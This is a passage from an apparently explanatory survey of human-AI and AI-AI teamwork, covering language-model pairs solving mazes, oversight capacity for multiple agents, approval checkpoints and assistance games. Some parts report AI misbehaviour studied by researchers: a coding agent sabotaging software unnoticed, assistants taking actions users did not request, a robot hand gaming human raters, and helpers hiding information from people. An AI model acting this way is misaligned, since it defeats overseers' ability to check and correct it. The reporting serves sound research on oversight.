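Grounding seems to help partly because it lets the pair plan. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for those that chose their route as they went. But after the researchers adjusted for model strength and maze difficulty, planning ahead made no clear difference for pairs that had done no grounding, while it was associated with a gain of about 0.24 for pairs with the highest grounding score. This makes sense because a pair that hasn't combined its maps would be planning a route through cells it knows nothing about.

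These are correlations, and language models did the scoring. A pair may also ground its words well because its members are good at mazes, in ways the adjustment doesn't account for.

### Who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also paired strong models with weaker ones. The table includes OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model from 2025, and GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5.

| First to speak | Partner | Average score | Mazes completed |
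|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 0.82 | 65% |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5 | 0.73 | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |

The mixed pairs did better than two weak models but worse than two strong ones, even though the stronger partner could veto any move. A veto doesn't produce a better move, and it helps only if the stronger partner detects that a move is bad. To do that, it may have to rely on the weaker partner's description of the cells.

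The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini did much better when o3 spoke first. o3 opened by explaining how to number the cells, stating where the start was, asking for the missing information and proposing a next step. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, it explained only the symbols on its map, and o3 partly copied this style. o3 still suggested coordinates, but it looked for the next good step instead of trying to put the whole map together.

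The order mattered only for some pairs. When o3 worked with the full GPT-4.1 instead of the mini version, the score was 0.76 whichever model started. The difference between the two orders for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano could be due to chance.

A more capable model can be a worse partner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to write short messages, which worked well with a copy of itself. With the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it scored 0.54 when it spoke first, while the less capable but wordier Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.71 with the same partner. Pro's short messages may have left out explanations that a copy of Pro could work out.

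Davidson and colleagues tested the value of a good opening with a method they call relay inference. A strong model starts a conversation with a weak one, and after a few messages another copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. With o3 as the strong model, a single opening message substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message gave them a common way to describe the maze. It could not have given them the solution, because o3 had seen only its own half of the maze at that point.

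When two weak models started instead and o3 joined later, o3 helped less the longer the weak models had already talked, perhaps because it copied their way of working. A strong model is therefore more useful at the start of such a conversation than near the end. The test used only one strong model and two weak ones. A standard set of instructions for describing the map might also have worked as well as a message from o3.

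### When to object

Two partners can understand each other perfectly and still defer to the wrong partner. In the maze, the weaker model should usually follow the stronger one's route, but the stronger one should accept the weaker one's reports about cells that only the weaker one can see. Deciding whom to believe is thus partly the same problem as weighting a partner's judgement, except that the right weight changes from one question to the next.

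In one conversation, Grok 3 mini, a small xAI model, proposed a good move, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini went over the relevant part of the map again and asked whether Gemini agreed. Gemini corrected itself, and they carried on. When Grok 3 mini started, the pair scored 0.88 on average, almost as high as two copies of Grok 3 mini (0.90) and higher than two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76).

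Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem when it worked with a copy of itself. The two sometimes agreed on a move and then kept asking each other to confirm it instead of proposing the next one. Neither took the lead, though they understood each other and had made no mistake about the maze. Sonnet 4's average score rose from 0.48 with a copy to 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first. Part of the low score with a copy came from the scoring method, which failed when the two copies explored separately.

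A team can have few disagreements and still work poorly. Davidson and colleagues found disagreements in about half of the conversations they examined. Disputes about facts were less common when a strong model spoke first than when a medium-strength model did, possibly because strong models explained their maps more clearly. They were also less common when a weak model spoke first, but probably because weak models seldom object.

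Two different models can do worse together than two copies of either one. When GPT-4.1-mini started a conversation with Grok 3, they averaged a score of 0.16 and completed no mazes. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, and two copies of Grok 3 averaged 0.41. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the mixed partners misunderstood each other, followed each other's mistakes, or both.

### A strong guide and a very weak solver

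In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested pairs of models on three other kinds of problem: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 short programming problems and 20 problems about planning routes for delivery vehicles with limited space. For the mathematics and programming problems, one model wrote an outline and the other turned it into a full answer. For the delivery problems, one model proposed a route and the other checked it.

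The strong models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The weak ones were very small versions of Qwen and Llama, with about half a billion and one billion parameters. The average scores were:

| Pair | Mathematics | Programming | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 79.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Two weak models | 52.0% | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| Strong guide, weak partner | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |

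Wang and colleagues suggest that the strong model's guidance overloads the weak model, which then ignores, oversimplifies or misreads parts of that guidance. On this view, a weak guide may do less harm because it writes at a level its partner can follow.

The evidence that stronger guides did harm is weak. In programming, Llama scored 54% with a copy of itself, 54% with Claude as its guide and 50% with GPT-4o. The largest drop in mathematics was for Qwen, from 58% with a copy of itself to 46% with GPT-4o, a difference of only six problems out of 50. The evidence that a much stronger guide failed to help is clearer. In the maze, a strong partner usually raised a weak model's score, but there both partners took part in every move, whereas here the weak model had to write the mathematical solutions and programs itself.

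The proposed remedy adjusts the strong model's guidance to how well the weak model seems to understand. The weak model answers first, and a formula estimates its confusion from features such as varied vocabulary, words like "maybe" and a lack of logical connections. The strong model only checks the answer if the estimate is low, suggests an approach if it is moderate, and breaks the problem into small steps if it is high. The pair repeats this until the strong model accepts the answer or they run out of rounds. Another version also shows the weak model up to three similar problems that the pair has already solved.

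| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guide without the remedy | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 51.0% | 43.5% | 66.6% |
| Adjusted guidance | 64.0% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
| Adjusted guidance and solved examples | 69.0% | 46.0% | 81.3% |

Adjusted guidance alone was no better than the simple prompt in programming. Its larger gain in mathematics may come partly from extra attempts, since the weak model could try again whenever the strong one rejected its answer. Wang and colleagues didn't compare adjusted guidance with a version that allowed the same number of attempts but always gave the same kind of guidance. They describe the first row of their table as weak models working alone, but its figures are identical to the strong-weak pairs' figures, so the table doesn't show whether weak models would have done better without a guide.

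The formula could also underestimate how much help a weak model needs when that model confidently gives a wrong answer in a clear, orderly way. The strong model might still catch the mistake when it checks the answer, but it would respond with only a brief correction, even if the weak model had misunderstood the whole problem.

It can be hard to tell why a weak model failed, as an example from the study shows. A rectangle is 8 cm long and its width is 3 cm less, so its area is 8 × 5 = 40. A weak model given a correct outline by a strong guide answered 25. Wang and colleagues say that it misunderstood the instruction for finding the width. But 25 is 5 × 5, so the model may have found the width correctly and then multiplied it by itself instead of by the length. A simple check is to ask the model only to multiply 8 by 5. If it can, the guide should give it one step at a time. If it can't, clearer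 instructions won't help, and the guide should do the multiplication itself.

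## What changes when one partner works much faster than the other?

A model that can't multiply 8 by 5 will fail however much time it has, but a slow partner may let the team down even when all its answers are right. An answer may come too late, after the soup has burned, or everyone else may have to wait for it. More skill doesn't solve either problem, and it can make both worse if it comes from thinking for longer.

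### Good answers that come too late

AI can be the slow partner. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out that asking a large language model to choose every move takes too long in the original Overcooked, where orders expire and food burns. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) measured the problem by having different models play in real time. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly, but their actions often earned almost nothing, while the more capable models took too long to answer.

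One remedy is to split the agent into two models that run in parallel. In *DPMT* (2025), a large model infers what the human partner intends while a small model chooses the actions, so the small model can act several times before the large one finishes. This works best if the person's plan changes less often than the state of the kitchen. When the person changes plan, the small model will act on the old plan until the large model infers the new one.

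When a person works with an agent that writes text or code, the person is usually the slower partner. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of a word. Adults read about 5.3 tokens per second, so the agents write six to nine times faster than people read.

### How many agents can one person direct?

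Researchers who wanted one person to operate several robots worked out a simple limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably well while its operator ignores it. If NT is the neglect time and IT is the time each interaction takes, the number of robots one person can direct, or the fan-out, is

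NT / IT + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. If an agent works well alone for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the person has time for four other agents while it works, which makes five in total. If agents do nothing useful while receiving attention, four of the five are working at any moment.

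In a mixed team, each agent's neglect time, or how long it can work alone, must be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. For example, two agents that each need 5 minutes of attention keep the person busy for 10. A third agent that can work alone for only 8 minutes would not fit the team, even if it needed very little attention.

The formula assumes that every agent gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, WT:

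NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each agent in the example also waits 5 minutes, the limit falls from five agents to 20 / (5 + 5) + 1 = 3. The person would then spend only 15 of every 30 minutes dealing with agents. The formula treats the other 15 as lost, which makes sense if the person hasn't noticed that an agent has stopped, but less sense if the agent is waiting because the person is busy with another one, since that time is already counted in the other agent's interaction time.

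### How the formula held up

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with races in which people directed up to 18 simulated robots through a maze to find 10 targets. One kind of robot stopped at every obstacle, another bounced off, and a third planned a way around. All three had the same controls, so each interaction should have taken about the same time. They could not measure that time directly, so they estimated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after each command by the average number of robots moving.

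| Robot | Average number moving | Time active per command | Estimated interaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The estimates in the last column did not differ significantly, as the formula predicts. But when a smaller display forced people to scroll, the estimate for the simplest robot rose well above the other two. People could then keep only about one of these robots moving and spent their time steering it instead of planning.

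An earlier attempt by Olsen and Wood failed because they measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped. This overestimated how long people would ignore it. People stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, or gave the robot short journeys because they didn't trust it with long ones.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a formula for how many robots one person can direct, which separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common older formulas overestimated how many robots people could direct. The larger the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's real ability, the further the team fell below its limit.

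By contrast, in the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out formula implied. The limit depended on how much neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which robots got attention. Good scheduling can therefore raise the limit in principle, but people who misjudge their robots may not reach it.

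Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, then used these to predict how quickly another 24 people would find nine goals with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less independent robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. The formula assumes that each robot has its own job, but here any robot could reach any goal.

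### The slowest step

Fan-out falls when agents get faster but people don't. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 10 need a person, and AI becomes 100 times faster at the other 90. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the project now takes 10.9 hours. It is about 9.2 times faster, not 100 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

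1 / (p + (1 − p) / s)

times faster. With p at 0.1, even an infinitely fast AI could make the project only 10 times faster. Halving the person's share to 5 hours would do more, because the project would then take 5.95 hours with the original AI and be about 17 times faster.

Directing more agents hardly helps after the improvement. Before it, the agent's share of a project took 90 hours and the person's took 10, so one person could direct up to 90 / 10 + 1 = 10 agents. Now the agent's share takes 0.9 hours, and the limit is 0.9 / 10 + 1 = 1.09. A second agent would spend nearly all its time waiting for the person.

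The calculation assumes that the person's 10 hours stay the same. They could shrink if the agent prepares its questions well, or grow if it produces much more material to check.

### Taking back control

A person can save time by stepping in only when something goes wrong. They must then notice the problem, work out what is happening and act, while the fast partner carries on. Suppose a driver needs 5 seconds to take over from an automated car travelling at 108 km/h. The car covers 150 metres in that time, so it must detect that it needs help at least 150 metres before the danger. Crandall and colleagues similarly point out that a robot's performance can keep falling after the operator turns back to it, so the operator has to return before the robot is in trouble.

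A supervisor may take longer to notice a problem than to solve it. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft, which followed a planned mission but needed new instructions when something unexpected happened. Of the total time aircraft spent waiting, 63% passed before the person noticed they needed help in the quieter sessions, and 72% in the busier ones.

In the most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds. People still missed other problems. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36% in this version, the smallest reduction among the four, and by as much as 67% in the others.

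Another version warned people about busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected aircraft that needed immediate help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the example shows that advice meant to free up people's attention can instead distract them.

### Directing several AI agents

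Software developers now face similar problems with coding agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once, most often three. All of them found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. Agents waited for answers to questions nobody had seen, and one developer couldn't remember their own instructions to an agent.

The researchers then tested a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record of each agent's work and shows which agents need attention. Each of 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool, and 20 minutes for another six without it:

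| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

The tool raised output per minute by 63%, but developers did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent. The experiment shows that better coordination can reduce waiting, but it left out reviewing and merging the code, a slow step that would remain in real work.

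A person who read everything an agent wrote would have almost no time to direct a second one. An agent that writes continuously at 40 tokens per second produces 48,000 tokens in 20 minutes, which take about 150 minutes to read. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can direct, is then 20 / 150 + 1, or about 1.13. Letting the agent work for longer doesn't help, because the reading time grows in proportion. Real agents also spend time running tests, so they write less than this, but a person who directs several of them will probably still have to skim or rely on summaries.

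People who skim an agent's work can miss serious problems. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their software. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Many had hardly reviewed the code. These figures don't show whether people miss more when they direct several agents.

A survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States gives some indirect evidence. People who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of mental fatigue from AI, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Work that needed more oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload, Fortune (2026) reports. Workers with this fatigue made 39% more major errors than other workers, according to iHeart's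 *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). A survey can't show whether overseeing AI caused the fatigue or the errors, since people with demanding jobs may oversee more AI, feel more fatigue and make more errors.

With experience, people approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The data don't show how many of the agent's mistakes these users caught.

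### Batches, checkpoints and slower machines

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the results afterwards. Of these four, only watching requires the person to keep up with the agent, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people often can't.

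**Batching** means reviewing several results together. Suppose an agent finishes a piece of work every 10 minutes. A person takes 5 minutes to review each piece, plus 5 minutes to get back into the subject at the start of each review session. Reviewing six pieces separately takes 60 minutes, and reviewing them together takes 35. However, the finished pieces wait an average of 25 minutes before the review begins. If the first piece is wrong and the others build on it, the agent may have to redo all six. One developer in Long's interviews found that reconciling overlapping work by several agents took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

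**Checkpoints** make the agent stop before certain actions. The person can then catch a mistake before it does harm, but the agent has to wait and the person has to pay attention each time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a version by Amazon in which the person can confirm an action or take over to change its details. It also warns of attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests for approval.

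Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

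| Arrangement | Requests for approval | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| AI model filters the actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The rules did not reliably save time compared with approving every action, partly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. The experiment can't show why, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. Unrequested actions are also not always unwelcome, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight.

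**Slowing the fast partner** gives the person more time before the next decision. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot has a longer neglect time but also makes less progress. Olsen and Wood's races included robots at different speeds, and multiplying the speed by the average number of robots moving gives the total distance they covered per unit of time:

| Robot | Speed | Average number moving | Distance covered |
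|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Stops at obstacles | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bounces off | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bounces off | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Slowing the simplest robots to a third of their top speed barely reduced the distance covered, because people couldn't keep even one of the fast ones moving all the time. Slowing the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed reduced the distance by about 45%, because they could deal with more obstacles by themselves. A team also needs more robots to cover the same ground if each one is slower. For agents that run on computers, this would mean paying for several slow ones to do the work of a fast one.

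## How can a more capable agent help when only the weaker partner knows the goal?

A person needs less time to direct a fast partner if the partner can work out most of what the person wants. In most of the tasks so far, both partners knew the goal, but here only the weaker one does, so the stronger one has to find out by watching or asking.

### Steering a robot arm

A robot arm has many joints, but the person moving it may have only a joystick. In shared autonomy, the person and the robot control the arm together. The robot can calculate an efficient path to any object on a table, but it doesn't know which object the person wants.

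A common approach is for the robot to guess the likeliest target and take more control as it becomes more confident. It therefore gives little help at the start, when it is least sure. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, have the robot help with all the possible targets at once. If b(g) is the probability that the person's goal is g, and Q(a, g) is the value of action a when the goal is g, the robot looks for the action with the highest value of

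Σ b(g) × Q(a, g),

where the sum runs over all the goals. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants the cup and a 40% chance that they want the canteen:

| Move | Value if the goal is the cup | Value if the goal is the canteen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, between the two | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Toward the cup | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Toward the canteen | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The robot should move forward, although this is not the best move for either goal. Moving toward the cup is better only when the cup is more than 70% likely to be the goal.

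The robot updates the probabilities after each joystick movement. It counts only the person's movements as evidence, not the arm's. Otherwise, each time it helped move the arm toward the cup, it would raise its estimate of the probability that the person wanted the cup.

The method also assumes that the robot will know the goal for certain after its next move. This makes the calculation fast but gives the robot no reason to ask questions. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because people keep moving the joystick anyway and would probably find questions annoying.

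Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They were significantly faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less. But they felt more in control with the older one and tended to prefer it. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older method) to 7 (prefer the new one), although with so few people the difference from neutral was not significant. One participant disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

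People who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the work and used the joystick only to correct it. Those who preferred the older method often pushed against the robot. The robot's model doesn't account for either habit, because it assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Someone who stops steering because the arm is already going the right way gives the robot no evidence that it has guessed the goal correctly.

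### A game with one secret

An assistance game treats the person as a player who can take the helper into account. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot with these features:

- Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and each has their own set of possible actions.
- Both receive the same reward, which depends on a value θ that describes what the person wants.
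- The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is at the start.

The robot's aim is always to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If it sees that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

This is a Dec-POMDP in which θ is the only private information. It is much easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP because the robot only needs to track the current state and the probability of each value of θ.

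In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If every value of θ is equally likely and the robot has seen nothing, its best choice is to make 50 of each item, which is worth 50. If it sees the person make two paperclips, and the person simply made what they liked more, then θ must be above 0.5, and its average value is 0.75. The robot should then make 90 paperclips, worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average. In this game, the weaker partner contributes mainly information, because the person's two paperclips are worth only 1.5 on average, but seeing them makes the robot's work worth 17.5 more on average.

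The person can do even better by choosing with the robot in mind. Suppose θ is 0.52, so they like paperclips only slightly more than staples:

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. They need no separate reward for teaching, because they benefit from what the robot learns. In this example, the robot doesn't have to expect a lesson. It would respond in the same way if it assumed the person was ignoring it, because such a person would make one of each only if they valued both equally.

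Other lessons work only if the robot expects them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the robot reasons that a person who wanted soup would have picked up tomatoes. Picking up something else therefore signals that the person doesn't want soup, but only if both understand the choice that way. The best pair of policies in an assistance game assumes that the partners could agree on such meanings beforehand, which strangers can't do.

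The robot can also gain from asking. In the example with the cup and the canteen, a robot that knew the target could earn a reward of 10 instead of 7. Asking would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the reward by less than 3 and the person answered reliably.

### Building someone else's house

Early studies of assistance games used at most about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an AI assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person sees the finished house, which is shown as a transparent blueprint. The team earns one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

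The assistant would be the much stronger builder if it could see the blueprint. In five minutes, programs that could see it finished at least 96% of a house, while people finished 42%.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard form of reinforcement learning, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that knows nothing about the house mostly places wrong blocks and loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

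Their solution was to separate guessing the goal from deciding what to do. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the game-playing program on which Maia was based. At each step:

1. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.
2. The program uses these estimates to simulate many possible continuations.
3. It chooses the action that leads to the best results on average.

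During training, the network compares its estimates with the real blueprint and the person's actions, so it learns about houses even when its own building goes badly.

Training also requires a simulated person. Programs that only tried to score points built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Programs that only imitated people, using 18 recorded sessions, made small mistakes that added up. After ten minutes, they had finished about 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. The researchers therefore used a program that plans ahead but stays close to the recorded behaviour, and it finished 75%.

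They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble common kinds of AI tool. One predicts what the person will do next and does it for them, much as a programming tool completes a line of code. The other starts from the same program and learns to imitate an expert human assistant. The results with the simulated person were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
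|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then had 16 people build a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

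The imitating assistant was a fairly weak competitor because it had only a few recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. The game also makes guessing the goal more valuable than it might be elsewhere, since the person had a complete blueprint but no way to show it to the assistant. Guessing is more useful when people find it hard to describe what they want, but designers then also find it harder to give the assistant correct goals to train on.

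Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and a task that only the simulated user knows. A model would then have a reason to ask what the user meant before it started work. They outline this idea but don't test it.

### Helping without guessing

A helper can also be useful without trying to infer the goal, by trying to leave the person with as many options as possible. Empowerment is one way to measure those options. If the result of every action is certain, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations they could bring about within a fixed number of steps. Suppose someone in a wheelchair can reach 4 places within ten steps, and could reach 16 if the helper moved a chair out of the way. Moving the chair raises their empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 to log₂ 16 = 4, wherever they want to go.

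A helper that tries to preserve the person's options can't mistake one goal for another, which is an advantage if the person wants something the designer never thought of. But it has little reason to finish a job. In Minecraft, for example, adding a roof helps complete one particular house but makes others more work to build. AssistanceZero, which guesses the goal, can dig a foundation when it knows little about the house and add the roof when it has seen enough. The Minecraft study didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant that tries to preserve options, so it doesn't show how much more guessing the goal helps than this simpler approach.

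Counting options also gives every option equal value. For example, unlocking a medicine cabinet gives a confused patient more options, but few people would consider that helpful.

*Smart Help* (2024) instead aims to preserve the person's chance to do things for themselves. Its simulated household robot earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have managed alone, so unnecessary help results in a net loss of 10 points. The robot has to estimate both what the person wants and what they can do.

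### When the person is mistaken

A helper that infers goals from behaviour can infer the wrong goal when the person acts on false beliefs. For example, if someone searches the kitchen for a phone that is in the car, the helper may conclude that they want something that is in the kitchen.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who forget but otherwise act sensibly on what they remember. Their simulated person has to look at an object in one room, walk along a corridor, and turn toward the matching object at the end. At each step, the person may forget what they saw. Someone with a 40% chance of forgetting looks at the object for longer, and someone with a 70% chance goes back to check. Someone who forgets at once guesses without looking.

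The helper knows where the person should go, but not how forgetful they are. It estimates this from their movements, and within 45 steps its average error had fallen by 90%. It can then do nothing, remind the person what they saw for a small penalty, or tell them which way to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful people just before the turn, and to give directions to those who forgot almost everything.

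The timing of the reminders makes sense because someone with a 40% chance of forgetting at each step has a 60% chance of remembering a single reminder after one step, but only about an 8% chance after five. For someone with a 90% chance of forgetting, even a reminder one step before the turn would usually fail. Zhu and colleagues tested the helper only with simulated people who forgot in exactly the way it assumed. Real people may also remember things wrongly, or be sure of something that was never true.

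People can also be wrong about what the helper has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and rated it highly. A robot that treated these ratings as accurate would learn to put its hand in front of balls. If it knew what people believed they had seen, it could learn that they wanted it to hold the ball.

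This works only if people's beliefs vary enough. Suppose that whenever people think the hand is holding the ball, they also think its grip is gentle. A rating of 6 could then mean that the grip adds 6 points and the gentleness adds none, or that each adds 3. Lang and Forré work out mathematically when this ambiguity disappears, but they don't test the method on real ratings.

### Steering a driver who is wrong about the road

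*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) describes a helper AI and a person who want the same thing but disagree about what their actions will lead to. Only the helper has a correct model of the world. The helper commits to a policy, and the person responds in the way that seems best to them. The helper should therefore choose the policy with the best real outcome given that response, even if another policy would be better with a partner who understood the situation.

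The model suits a self-driving car whose driver can take over at any time. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) gives a simple rule for when the driver will do so. The driver compares the car's action with the one they think is best, and takes over if the expected loss from accepting the car's action exceeds the trouble of taking over.

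Suppose the car knows that a flood has slowed two of three roads, and the driver doesn't. The driver considers taking over to be as bad as losing 8 minutes:

| Road the car proposes | Time the driver expects | Real time | Driver's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Accepts | 60 minutes |
| Middle | 25 minutes | 40 minutes | Accepts | 40 minutes |
| Long | 35 minutes | 35 minutes | Takes over and drives the short road | 60 minutes |

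The car should propose the middle road because the driver would reject the long road, even though it is faster. The car needs only a rough idea of how much the driver dislikes taking over, since any figure between 5 and 15 minutes leads to the same choice. Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues similarly found in *Multi-view Sequential Games* (2017), an earlier version of their work, that a helper's model of the person did not have to be accurate for the helper to be useful.

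The car could instead tell the driver about the flood. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes between changing a partner's beliefs and taking those beliefs into account when acting. A driver who believes the warning will accept the long road and save another 5 minutes. If the driver doesn't believe it, the car can still propose the middle road. The car loses nothing by trying unless the explanation takes more than 5 minutes. Steering someone without an explanation makes more sense when there is no time to talk, or when the person would not understand.

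### Hiding things from the person

In the original assistance game and the Minecraft study, both players can see everything, except that the helper doesn't know the goal. When the person can't see everything, the helper's actions can affect what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering with observation if the helper could have taken another action that would have given the person more information about the state of the world.

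Even a helper with the right aims can gain by hiding something. Laidlaw and colleagues do argue that assistance games remove a reason to deceive people, because the helper's reward depends on what the person really wants, not on their approval.

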